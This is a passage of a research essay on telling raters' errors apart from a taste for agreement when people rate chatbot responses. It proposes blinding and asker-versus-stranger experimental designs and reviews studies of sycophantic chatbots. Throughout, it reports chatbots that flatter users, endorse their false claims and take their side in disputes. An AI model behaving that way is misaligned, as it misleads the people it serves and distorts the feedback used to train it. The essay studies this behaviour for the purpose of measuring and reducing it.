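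These first ratings look like a clear case of rater error. Participants wanted a television with 8K resolution, believed a false statement about it, and changed their minds when they learned the truth. The case is clear, however, because the outcome served as an answer key. The chatbot also misled people about a product rather than endorsing a belief they held, so a taste for agreement could have had little influence on the ratings.

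Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected second ratings of everyday chatbot conversations. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate certain conversations, and to rate them again when they opened an email that seemed to be about the same subject. The extension recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

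Trust fell in 32 of the 71 pairs and rose in 8. It was the only measure with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Ratings of accuracy fell in 20 pairs and rose in 3, a more lopsided split, but the change was not significant, perhaps because a few of the eight participants made most of the revisions. About 69% of the recorded use was for homework and assignments, and advice on relationships was rare. The study had no group that gave a second rating without a related event, so some of the decline may be the usual drift of high first ratings towards the average.

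The interviews give more information about why people revised their ratings. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. This participant had made an error, which outside information corrected. Another became more critical because the repeated surveys drew attention to how affirming the chatbot was, and decided not to take its feedback too seriously. The surveys worked like the warning banner, and the participant received no new evidence about whether the advice had been good. Another participant instead raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy, having consulted several papers after discussing a school project.

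### Why regret does not prove that the first rating was an error

Good advice can turn out badly. Suppose a chatbot recommends an apology that has a 70% chance of restoring a friendship. It will fail for three users in ten, and many of them will lower their rating, although both the advice and the original rating were sensible. Researchers can allow for this by asking users at the start how likely the advice is to work. If users expect a 30% failure rate and 30% of them are disappointed, their expectations were accurate on average, but if 64% are disappointed, they were too optimistic.

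Regret can also reflect a change in what people care about. Painful consequences, like payment, can raise β. A rater like the physiologist would then choose the agreeing response much less often when asked again, with hardly any change in belief. An analyst who counted this reversal as a corrected error would miss the taste for agreement that the rater had when making the first choice.

The absence of regret is just as ambiguous. Suppose the chatbot tells the user that leaving the friend out was reasonable, the user never apologises, and the friend stops calling. The user may see this as proof that the friend was oversensitive and rate the advice even more highly. The outcome is not independent evidence, because advice about a quarrel affects both what happens next and how the user interprets it, whereas the chatbot in the shopping experiment could not change whether a television had 8K resolution.

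A better second survey would ask users whether the advice now seems right and, separately, which response they would rather have received. Users who now think the advice was wrong and would choose the other response may have made an error, subject to the doubts above. Those who think it was wrong but would still choose it fit the definition of a taste for agreement, at least as far as they can know they were wrong without an answer key. A randomly chosen group should answer the same questions after the same delay but before learning what happened, so that researchers can separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of time. For the weekend trip, the new information could be the friend's own account, which the user may never have heard.

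## Hiding the belief from raters, or changing whose belief it is

In belief blinding, researchers hide the stated view from raters or change whose view it is. Either change should weaken a taste for agreement without telling raters which response is correct. Warnings, payments and later outcomes instead change what raters know or how much they care about being right.

There are three ways to do this, and each removes different parts of the choice model.

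| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's view from what raters see | All of τ; trust in the user's word | Misconceptions that raters already held; style |
| Give the same pair to the asker and to strangers, then compare their choices | Style; misconceptions that both groups hold equally | Differences in belief and knowledge; the asker's taste minus the strangers' taste |
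| Record raters' own views, then randomly show them agreeing or opposing responses | Trust in another user's word; the wish to please another user; style, if each response agrees with some raters and opposes others | Raters' belief in their own view; their taste for hearing agreement |

### Deleting the user's view

Researchers can use deletion on ordinary preference data by taking a pair of responses to a user who stated a view, cutting the view from the prompt, and recruiting new raters. Half see the shortened prompt and half see the original, and both groups compare the same two responses. In the fingernail example, the claim makes up nearly the whole message, so the researcher has to replace it with a question, such as whether nails grow after death.

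If raters choose the agreeing response less often once the user's view is deleted, they had been responding to that view, either because they liked agreement with it or because they trusted it. A company can delete views from the same conversations it used to train its reward model, which is an advantage over writing special prompts.

Real responses often reveal the user's view. An agreeing response may open with "you are right", and a correcting one with "many people think so, but". Researchers can measure how often raters work out the view by asking blinded raters afterwards which side they think the user was on. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time, so if 70% of the guesses are right, about 40% of raters worked out the view and half of the others guessed correctly by luck.

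Deleting the stated view would reduce the physiologist's agreeing choices from 45% to 14% if there were no leak. If the physiologist works out the view in 40% of cases, the share falls only to about 27%, so an analyst who ignores the leak will underestimate the taste for agreement.

Researchers could cut phrases such as "you are right" from the responses that both groups see. But a rater with a taste for agreement may enjoy those phrases, so cutting them could also lead researchers to underestimate that taste. Or they could keep only pairs in which neither response mentions the user. The user's belief is easier to hide in these pairs, but they may also be the least sycophantic in the dataset.

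Deleting the user's belief can also make a good correction look odd, because the user no longer seems to have claimed anything. Blinded raters may reject the correction as rude or irrelevant. They would then choose the agreeing response more often, which would hide part of the drop the researchers are looking for.

Some views have to stay in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena user who wanted a day in Paris without museums gave information that any rater needs. The same goes for a user who mentions a symptom while offering a diagnosis. Deletion works best for factual claims that a rater can judge without knowing who made them.

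Researchers who blind their annotators usually hide something other than the user's view. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), two annotators checked an automatic measure of sycophancy on chatbot replies to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The annotators did not know which model had written a reply or how the researchers had accessed it, but they did read the user's original message. They also scored features of the replies rather than choosing the one they preferred. A limited search found no study that hid the user's view from people choosing between chatbot responses, but one may exist because the search concentrated on comparisons between askers and third parties.

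### The same responses, judged by askers and strangers

Researchers can also leave the view in place and change who judges the responses. The person who stated the view chooses between two responses, and strangers then choose between the same two. If both groups care equally about accuracy and have similar tastes in style, the difference between their log-odds of choosing the agreeing response is:

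2β(p₁ − p₂) + (τ₁ − τ₂)

Here p₁ and τ₁ are the asker's belief and taste for agreement, and p₂ and τ₂ are the strangers'.

The first term is rarely zero. Askers usually believe their own claims more firmly than strangers do, and may have better reasons to. Suppose the user who left a friend out of a weekend trip knows that the friend has turned down every camping trip for years, but forgets to tell the chatbot. The user gives the agreeing response an 80% chance of being right, while strangers give it 40%. With β at 2, the user chooses it 77% of the time and the strangers 40%. None of this 37-point gap comes from a taste for agreement, and any error is on the strangers' side.

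To reduce this problem, researchers can ask the user to write down every relevant fact before seeing a response, and show the list to the strangers. The user's account may be one-sided, but it gives both groups similar information. For claims like the one about fingernails, where private facts hardly matter, researchers could look for strangers who are as sure of the misconception as the asker is. But these strangers would also learn from the correction that they are wrong, and might dislike it for the same reason. The comparison would then measure only the extra taste for agreement that comes from having stated the view oneself.

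The second term is the difference between askers' and strangers' taste for agreement. If strangers choose agreement out of kindness as strongly as askers choose it out of pride, the term is zero even though both groups have the taste. Researchers can investigate this by randomly asking strangers to pick either the response they would want to receive or the one they think the user would want. If those asked what the user would want choose agreement more often, part of the strangers' preference depends on what they think users like.

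It would also help to have each participant judge one pair of responses about their own quarrel and another about someone else's. People differ in how much attention they pay to accuracy and how much they dislike bluntness, but these differences would affect both of a participant's choices in much the same way.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) follows a similar procedure for a different question. Participants rated dialogues they had taken part in, and three outsiders then rated each dialogue, to find out whose perception of similarity in writing style better reflected the participants' preferences. The instructions asked the outsiders to judge "as if they were the users". This would be a poor choice for a study of agreement, because it encourages outsiders to imitate the asker's taste when the study is supposed to show how their judgments differ from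 the asker's.

Sharma and colleagues used only third-party raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed datasets that include both real users and crowdworkers playing users, but the two groups did not judge the same responses. A limited search found no study in which the people who asked the questions and third-party raters chose between the same responses, some agreeing with the asker and others correcting them.

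### Real and imagined quarrels

The nearest substitute comes from two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026). In the first, 804 people each read one of four disputes from Reddit and imagined themselves as its author. They then read a chatbot's reply, which either took the author's side or, like the top Reddit comment, said the author was in the wrong. In the second, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

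In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic advice about 9% higher in quality. On a seven-point scale, the estimated effect was 0.64 points for imagined disputes and 0.46 points for real ones, with overlapping margins of error. If people had a much stronger taste for agreement about their own affairs, the real disputes should have produced the larger effect. However, the experiments also used different disputes and exchanges of different lengths, so this is weak evidence that the asker's role makes no difference.

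Neither experiment compared sycophancy with neutrality. In the experiment on real conflicts, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had asked for conflicts in which it was unclear who was at fault, so some participants must have been largely in the right and had good reason to mark down a chatbot that condemned them.

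The sycophantic advice also raised people's ratings of how right they had been, by about two points in the imagined disputes and one point in the real ones, compared with the critical advice. Participants judged the quality of the advice after reading it, so they may have rated it highly because it had convinced them. In their written comments, they mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the chatbot had been sycophantic or critical. Many apparently took the sycophantic chatbot for an honest judge, which looks more like rater error than a taste for agreement.

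The experiment on imagined disputes also varied tone. Half of the replies were plain, and half had the same content in the style of a close friend. The regression estimates for sycophancy were 0.61 points for moral trust and 0.83 points for willingness to use the chatbot again. The estimates for the interaction between sycophancy and friendly tone were −0.63 and −0.57. If the plain style was the baseline, as seems likely, sycophancy in friendly replies had almost no effect on moral trust and raised willingness to return by only about 0.26 points.

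These estimates are imprecise, and the researchers report no similar interaction for perceived quality. Still, the estimates suggest that part of people's objection to a correction may be to its cold style rather than to the disagreement.

### Recording raters' own views first

Researchers can ask each rater's opinion before showing any response, instead of comparing two people. For example, they might ask whether a four-day working week should become the standard and how sure the rater is. They then randomly assign each rater a response that agrees or disagrees with that opinion. This design has no other user for raters to trust or please.

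A response in favour of the four-day week agrees with the policy's supporters and disagrees with its critics, so researchers can show the same text to both groups. If the text is unusually well written, both groups rate it higher, and the effect of style cancels out when researchers average the effect of agreement across the groups. This doesn't work if a chatbot writes a new reply each time, because the replies that agree may also be warmer.

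The main weakness of random assignment is that people think their own views are correct. A rater who supports the four-day week will usually find the supporting response more accurate, whether or not they enjoy agreement. If raters see both responses and choose one, with β at 2, a rater who is 80% sure of their view and has no taste for agreement picks the matching response 77% of the time. So does a rater who is 60% sure and has a taste for agreement (τ) of 0.8. Random assignment cannot separate these raters because the researchers assigned only the response.

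Raters' confidence helps to separate error from a taste for agreement. At 50% confidence, belief favours neither response, so only taste can make the matching one more popular. Raters with no such taste split evenly, while those with a τ of 0.8 choose the matching response 69% of the time. Researchers can estimate the split at 50% from raters with different levels of confidence. But people who are barely attached to a view may not care whether anyone confirms it, so the estimate could understate the taste of people with firm opinions.

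Another design keeps a piece of work the same but changes who is said to have written it. Naveed and Fain tested chatbots this way, using a published benchmark of arguments, poems and mathematical work. Excluding ties, the ordinary version of their chatbot gave more positive feedback in 79.5% of comparisons when the user claimed to have written the piece and 45.6% when the user denied writing it. Researchers could test raters in a similar way by having each one judge feedback on their own email and on a stranger's. If people prefer inflated praise only for their own email, they may have a taste for praise, although they may also think more highly of their own work.

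### Discussing policies and making decisions

In one of their studies, Naveed and Fain also asked 200 people for their opinions on three policies, and how confident they were in them, before they discussed each policy with one of the four versions of the chatbot. Participants rated the objective version 0.71 to 0.81 points lower on respect and 0.47 to 0.64 points lower on satisfaction, on five-point scales.

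The two deliberately sycophantic versions may have gained nothing over the ordinary version because the ordinary version was already agreeable. On a benchmark with two possible answers, where a neutral model would agree with the user's stated view about half the time, the objective version agreed 54.8% of the time, the ordinary version 71.7%, and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%. The participants' response therefore wasn't proportional to the amount of agreement, since they disliked getting much less than usual but did not reward getting more.

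Naveed and Fain could not separate agreement from tone, but their records of initial opinions could help. If the objective version lost points mainly with participants whose opinions it disputed, disagreement would be a likely cause. If it lost as many with participants whose opinions it supported, tone would be the better explanation. The records of confidence would then help researchers check how much participants disliked disagreement because they thought the chatbot was mistaken.

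Conlon and Schwardmann also recorded participants' leanings first. For each decision, they then randomly assigned participants to no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots' instructions differed only in that the more sycophantic one was told to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

Both a belief in one's own leaning and a taste for agreement would make the more sycophantic chatbot more attractive, yet participants liked it less. One reason may be that they valued information. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, and the more sycophantic one tended to reduce them less. The ordinary chatbot also moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, while the more sycophantic one produced no detectable movement.

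Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot lower than the ordinary one, even though it made them more certain of their decisions. This is evidence against an unlimited taste for agreement, but mostly for decisions that involve little personal pride. People have less reason to be embarrassed when they learn that they should put less money in the stock market than when they learn that they treated a friend badly.

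Conlon and Schwardmann tested demand by asking participants whether they wanted a future conversation to use the same chatbot or a different one, and carried out one of the answers for a random 1% of participants. People who chose "different" did not know what they would get, so their answers are weaker evidence of what they wanted than a choice between chatbots they had already tried would be.

### Choosing among three chatbots

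In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, each of the 500 participants briefly discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots described earlier, then picked one to continue with. The chatbots came in random order, labelled Model A, B and C.

Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected if choices were split evenly among the three chatbots. The reported test statistic implies that the other two received 25.0% and 20.4%, but it doesn't show which chatbot received which share. The preference did not depend significantly on the topic, and participants were no more likely to pick the chatbot they had tried first.

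Using a neutral chatbot makes this comparison fairer than using one that condemns the user. But to produce the neutral replies, the researchers had a language model write an ordinary reply and then, in an extra step, remove any validating or affirming language. This editing may have made the neutral replies flatter or more abrupt, despite the identical instructions on tone. Some of the preference for the sycophantic chatbot could therefore be a preference for style.

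A longer experiment in the same paper suggests that the appeal of agreement is not just novelty. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with one of the three kinds of chatbot or had no conversations. The researchers chose topics that involved something unwise the user had done or was considering, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those who talked to the neutral one, and the gap widened over time, even though the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, which suggests that they believed at least some of it.

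### How much agreement, and compared with what

The experiments seem to disagree about whether people like sycophancy, but they compare different amounts of it. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested a wider range. They had a language model write replies to people involved in conflicts, at five levels of validation:

- Critical: questions the user's perspective.
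- Neutral: neither supports nor opposes it.
- Affirmative: supports it politely and to a limited extent.
- Sycophantic: takes the user's side and praises them.
- Hyper-sycophantic: endorses everything and flatters the user effusively.

The analysis included 501 questionnaires about personal conflicts and 502 about conflicts at work. Trust in the chatbot and its perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative level, then fell as the replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth usually peaked at the affirmative level, but in personal conflicts about relationships it rose again at the hyper-sycophantic level.

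This pattern could reconcile much of the other evidence. An experiment that compares condemnation with support should find that people like agreement, while one that compares a supportive chatbot with an even more supportive one should find indifference or dislike. The choice model represents taste with a single number, τ, but τ may depend on how strongly the response agrees. A study that finds no taste for extreme flattery may miss a taste for moderate agreement, so researchers should say which levels they compared.

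The levels of sycophancy differ in tone as well as agreement. Hyper-sycophantic replies are both effusive and uncritical, and readers may have distrusted the effusiveness. Participants were also reading scripted conflicts, and it is easier to notice flattery of a fictional person than of oneself. Trust is also different from preference, as the study of warning labels suggested too.

### What raters' reasons can establish

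A seemingly simple way to distinguish error from taste is to ask raters why they chose a response. In the choice among three chatbots, people who picked the sycophantic one tended to cite feeling understood rather than getting more useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Another experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* supports these answers without asking participants about a choice. The researchers randomly assigned 391 people to discuss a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher on emotional support, by 0.54 standard deviations, and on recognition of the user's strengths, by 0.73. The difference on practical advice and new perspectives was only 0.07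 and not statistically significant.

These results fit a taste for agreement, since people liked the sycophantic chatbot more without finding it more informative, but they do not rule out rater error. Someone who wrongly thinks they behaved well may feel understood because the chatbot seems to have grasped the facts, and would think a chatbot that disagrees has misunderstood the situation. Participants' certainty about what to do next also rose more with the sycophantic chatbot, so some may have believed more of what it told them.

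Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined how well people's stated priorities match what they reward. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of several chatbot qualities, such as being factual or reflecting their values. Participants then held several conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every response. Afterwards, they rated the qualities of the response they had chosen and how much each quality had mattered in their choice.

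Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities did little to predict which measurable features of a text they rewarded. The study used the share of numbers and capitalised words, for example, as a rough measure of how informative a response was. People who gave a quality more importance did not reward its text measure noticeably more (an average effect of 0.08 rating points), but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality (an average of 0.93 points).

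Chen and colleagues report that the reasons people gave for their choices reflected how they perceived the response more than its measured features. A rater who says "I chose it because it was accurate" may be sincerely describing an impression that other features created. In PRISM, for instance, people perceived longer responses as more factual. Length also had the strongest association with ratings of any measured feature, although the survey had not asked about it.

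Chen and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) argument that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements and explain those judgements with plausible theories about what should have mattered. Most people think accuracy should matter in a factual answer, so raters who were swayed by agreement may sincerely give accuracy as their reason.

Average ratings from PRISM may show a trace of this. The table compares how important people rated each quality beforehand, on a scale from 0 to 100, with how important they rated it as a reason for an actual choice, on a scale from 1 to 100.

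| Quality | Importance beforehand | Importance as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects the person's values or culture | 54.2 | 67.0 |

Participants considered reflecting their values the least important quality beforehand, but it is the only one that gained importance when they explained real choices. People may like agreement with their values more than they expect to, but the study's design could also explain the gain. Participants could mark a reason as not applicable, and they did so for values in 21% of the conversations without a set topic, which removed many cases where values were irrelevant. About 61% of all the conversations were also about values or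 controversial subjects by design. Separately, a response can reflect someone's values without endorsing a false claim.

Raters' stated reasons are better evidence of a taste for agreement than of error. A rater's claim that a response was accurate is only weak evidence of error, because a rater with a taste for agreement might say the same. "I know it's wrong, but I'd rather hear it" is much better evidence of taste, because it is awkward to admit and few people would invent it to justify an honest mistake. Many people with that taste would not admit it or not notice it, so counting such statements underestimates how common it is.

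Specific requests may reveal more than general reasons. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight in their ratings, but their stated priorities did not predict this weight. Chen and colleagues detected the requests with rules that missed most of the indirect ones, so asking every rater for a request would be better than searching for requests in open comments.

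In a study of agreement, researchers could ask raters to edit the correcting response until they would be happy to receive it. In the fingernail example, if a rater only softens the opening, they object to its style. If they replace the correction with the claim that nails keep growing, they probably believe the claim. The rater most likely to have a taste for agreement is the one who deletes the correction but, when asked, says it was true.

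## Combining the designs in one study

Deleting the user's view doesn't correct raters' misconceptions, and showing raters the correct answer doesn't remove any taste they have for agreement. A researcher who uses both methods in one experiment can estimate error and taste from the same questions and pairs of responses.

### Four versions of each question

The experiment has four conditions. The user either states the false view or only asks the question, and raters either see the correct answer or don't. All four use the pair of responses about fingernails from the prompt flip, which make sense in every condition because they never mention the user. In two conditions, a short note above the responses gives the correct answer and a source. In the other two, the note gives an irrelevant fact of the same length, such as that nails are made of keratin, so that raters who see the answer don't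 also have more to read.

Each rater judges many questions but sees only one version of each. The researcher rotates the versions so every rater and every question contributes to all four cells. Raters choose a response, then estimate how likely each response is to be right. In some extra questions the user is right, so raters can't assume the note always contradicts the user.

The hypothetical results below follow from the choice model with β = 2, τ = 0.8 and no difference in style. Raters who don't see the answer give the false response a 40% chance of being right (p = 0.40), whether or not the user states a view. Raters who see the answer believe it, so p = 0. The table gives the share of raters who choose the false response, with the log-odds in brackets.

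| Hypothetical results | User states the false view | User states no view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer hidden | 60% (0.4) | 40% (−0.4) |
| Correct answer shown | 23% (−1.2) | 12% (−2.0) |

### Why the order of removal changes the percentages

Removing both causes lowers the share of false choices from 60% to 12%, a fall of 48 points. How much of the fall each cause seems to account for depends on which one the researcher removes first, even though τ is 0.8 throughout. Deleting the user's view first lowers the share to 40%, so taste seems to account for 20 points and error for the other 28. Showing the answer first lowers it to 23%, so error seems to account for 37 points and taste for 11.

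Taste's contribution in percentage points changes because the same influence moves more choices when raters are nearly undecided than when most have made up their minds. On the log-odds scale, taste adds 0.8 both times (from −0.4 to 0.4, and from −2.0 to −1.2), and error adds 1.6 both times. Researchers should therefore report the log-odds or all four percentages, since "taste explains 20 points" is true only of raters who don't know the answer. The percentages are still useful to a company because they show how many false choices it would prevent by removing the taste. In this hypothetical case, it would prevent 20 in every 100 if its raters worked without an answer key, but 11 if they had one.

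The order of the two changes matters less if error and taste belong to different people. In the earlier hypothetical group, half the raters resembled the unsure rater and half the physiologist. The split was 19 points for error and 14 for taste with the answer shown first, and would be 18 and 15 with the view deleted first. But pooling a mixed group's choices distorts the estimate of τ. The group's average τ is also 0.8, yet the log-odds of its pooled choices give 0.67 with the answer hidden and 0.96 with it shown, because the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. Researchers can avoid this by fitting a model that gives each rater their own τ, which requires each rater to judge many pairs in every cell.

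### Why the cells with the answer shown are easier to interpret

When raters can't see the answer, they may treat the user's view as evidence. Suppose some raters have no taste for agreement but raise p from 0.40 to 0.60 when the user states the false view. They would produce the same 60% and 40% as raters who like agreement but don't treat the user's view as evidence. The two groups' results differ only in the cells where raters see the answer.

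| Hypothetical raters | Hidden, view stated | Hidden, no view | Shown, view stated | Shown, no view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for agreement only | 60% | 40% | 23% | 12% |
| Trust in the user's word only | 60% | 40% | 12% | 12% |
| Both | 77% | 40% | 23% | 12% |

When raters are shown the answer, the gap in log-odds between the stated-view and no-view cells is τ. When the answer is hidden, the gap also includes trust in the user's word. For the raters with both motives, the two gaps are 0.8 and 1.6, so trust adds 0.8. The same difference would appear if raters had a stronger taste for agreement when they were uncertain, so researchers should also check whether the raters' own estimates of p rose when the user stated a view.

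Another check is to attribute the false view to somebody else. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this with language models, using prompts that attribute the same answer to the user, to an unqualified third party such as a friend, or to an expert. In a study of raters, the user might write that a friend thinks nails keep growing, without giving their own opinion. If the friend seems as well informed as the user, raters in the hypothetical study who relied on the user's word should still choose the false response 60% of the time, while those who only wanted to agree with the user should drop to 40%.

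The paper also includes prompts that state how reliable a source is, for example that it is correct 50% of the time. Researchers could tell raters that users who made claims like this one were right half the time. When there are only two possible answers, such a claim gives no evidence about which is correct, so raters who still favour agreement probably like it for its own sake.

### How many judgements the study needs

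The most important comparison is between 23% and 12%. If q₁ and q₂ are the two shares, the number of judgements needed in each cell is:

n = 7.85 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] ÷ (q₁ − q₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level. With the unrounded hypothetical shares, 23.15% and 11.92%, n is about 176 judgements per cell, or about 700 across the four cells.

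Detecting a weaker taste requires a much larger study. If τ were 0.4, the 23% would become 17%, and each cell would need about 810 judgements. Trust in the user's word is also harder to estimate than taste, because the estimate uses all four cells. For the hypothetical raters with both motives, estimating trust would take about 310 judgements per cell.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, suggests calculating the smallest effect a test could detect when the sample size is fixed. With 100 judgements per cell, the hypothetical study could reliably detect a rise from 12% to about 27%, or a τ of about 1.0. If the study found no significant difference, τ could still be 0.8.

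All these figures assume independent judgements. One rater's judgements tend to resemble each other, so 20 from the same person provide less information than one each from 20 people. The usual correction multiplies n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per rater in a cell. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one rater's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If, hypothetically, m is 20 and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95 and each cell needs about 343 judgements instead of 176. Asking each rater for more judgements helps only up to a point, because with this ρ one rater can never count for more than 20 independent judgements.

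Judgements of the same question also resemble each other. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy in language models, used the design effect to plan a human check of 480 items because they came from only ten medical questions. If each question in the hypothetical study receives ten judgements per cell and ρ for questions is 0.1, the design effect rises by roughly 0.9, to 2.85. Each cell then needs about 500 judgements, for example from 25 raters who each judge 20 of 50 questions.

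Rotating the versions should reduce this number. A rater who often picks false responses does so in all four cells, so comparing the cells largely cancels out this habit. It also largely cancels out the difficulty of a question, but not differences in how much raters like agreement.

Ignoring the correction can make a result look far more certain than it is. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two AI models by resampling real ratings. In one dataset, raters had judged social media comments in batches of 20. Telling the models apart by accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches, but 2,500 when it kept raters with their batches. For some other measures, keeping the batches only doubled the number of ratings needed. Researchers can also use resampling to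 calculate margins of error without guessing ρ, by repeatedly drawing whole raters, with all their choices, and whole questions.

### Adding askers

The four cells measure third-party raters' taste for agreement. To include askers, researchers can first give people a list of factual questions. Anyone who gives a false answer, such as that nails keep growing after death, becomes an asker and writes a message to a chatbot about that question. The asker and several third-party raters then read this message, the note with the correct answer, and the same two responses. Askers can't judge their own question in a cell that requires no view, because they already have one. They can instead judge neutral questions from other people, which shows how often they choose false responses for reasons unrelated to agreement.

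This arrangement removes the main obstacle to comparing askers with strangers: askers usually believe their own claims more firmly. If both groups accept the note, p is 0 for both, and the difference in their log-odds is the askers' τ minus the strangers' τ. If askers have a τ of 1.6, they choose the agreeing response 40% of the time, compared with 23% for strangers, and researchers need about 114 independent judgements per group to detect the difference.

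The result would help a company decide whose ratings to use. If askers have a strong taste for agreement and strangers have hardly any, the company could give less weight to thumbs-up clicks and more to paid annotators' ratings. If both groups have the same taste, switching from one to the other won't help. Without askers, the study would be a poor guide to what users reward.

Workplace research gives some reason to expect a difference. In *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, Peck and Levashina (2017) combined studies of how people try to impress interviewers and managers. These efforts raised interview ratings more when the person being impressed gave the rating than when an observer did. They include self-promotion as well as flattery, so the parallel with agreement is loose. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon's review of research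 on flattery and similar tactics, found a small effect on performance ratings and a stronger one on liking. It may therefore matter whether researchers ask raters which response is better or which they would rather receive.

Strangers aren't very good at imagining being the user, though asking them would be cheaper. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) reports that people who had to infer somebody else's preferences often got them wrong. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 200 conversations about films from the viewpoint of the person seeking a recommendation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single rating was 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for humanness. Averaging about five ratings raised these figures to 0.69, 0.47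 and 0.41. A stranger's guess about how warm an exchange felt to the user is therefore especially unreliable.

Müller and colleagues also found that ratings of many supposedly separate qualities, including accuracy and satisfaction, mostly followed a single overall impression. If a study asks strangers which response is more accurate and which is more pleasant, both answers may reflect that overall impression.

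Askers' ratings also have weaknesses. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solving crosswords found one language model significantly more helpful than the others, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles. The paper suggests that confident, fluent misinformation may seem helpful. The asker arm therefore needs the correct answer.

### Noise and repeated judgements

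In the hypothetical study, raters who know the answer and have no user to agree with still choose the false response 12% of the time. Real raters may be less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Raters could answer "about the same", so some of the remaining 32% may have been ties instead of reversals. With so few raters, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

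Random clicks move every cell towards 50%. If a fifth of the choices in the hypothetical study were random, the 23% and 12% would become 29% and 20%, and the estimate of τ from these cells would fall from 0.8 to 0.50. With the answer hidden, the estimate would fall only to 0.64. Random clicking therefore cannot make a taste for agreement appear where there is none, but it can make a real one look smaller. It also produces a gap between the two estimates that a researcher could mistake for trust in the user's word.

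Repeating some questions a few days later helps measure the noise and can also show how a taste for agreement is distributed among raters. The 23% could mean that every rater has the same mild taste, in which case they should make the same choice twice 64% of the time. Or an eighth of the raters might always choose agreement while the rest choose as they do in the control. That would also produce 23%, but raters would repeat their choice 82% of the time.

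People sometimes change their answers for reasons other than carelessness. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered six of the comparisons twice in every session, over three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, more often on comparisons with difficult trade-offs. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others varied without a clear pattern. A study of agreement could likewise repeat some questions within a session and others several days later. Changes within a session are more likely to be noise, while the additional changes over several days may include real changes of mind.

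### Choices that are not preferences

Some recorded choices may reflect neither error nor taste. Bijean Ghafouri and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should establish whether ratings are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- Non-attitudes: the rater has no opinion but answers because the task requires it.
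- Constructed preferences: the rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out.
- Measurement artifacts: the rater misreads the task or the response.
- Genuine preferences: the answer reflects a real attitude, though perhaps a weak one.

To find the first three, the researchers looked for people who had scored similar material differently. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items had scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the prompt and response were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole, because they selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. A 15-point change in a score also doesn't necessarily reverse a choice between two responses.

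Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent ratings don't necessarily average out, because the inconsistency can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harmful prompts, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. The researchers say the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which counts against inattention as the whole explanation. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

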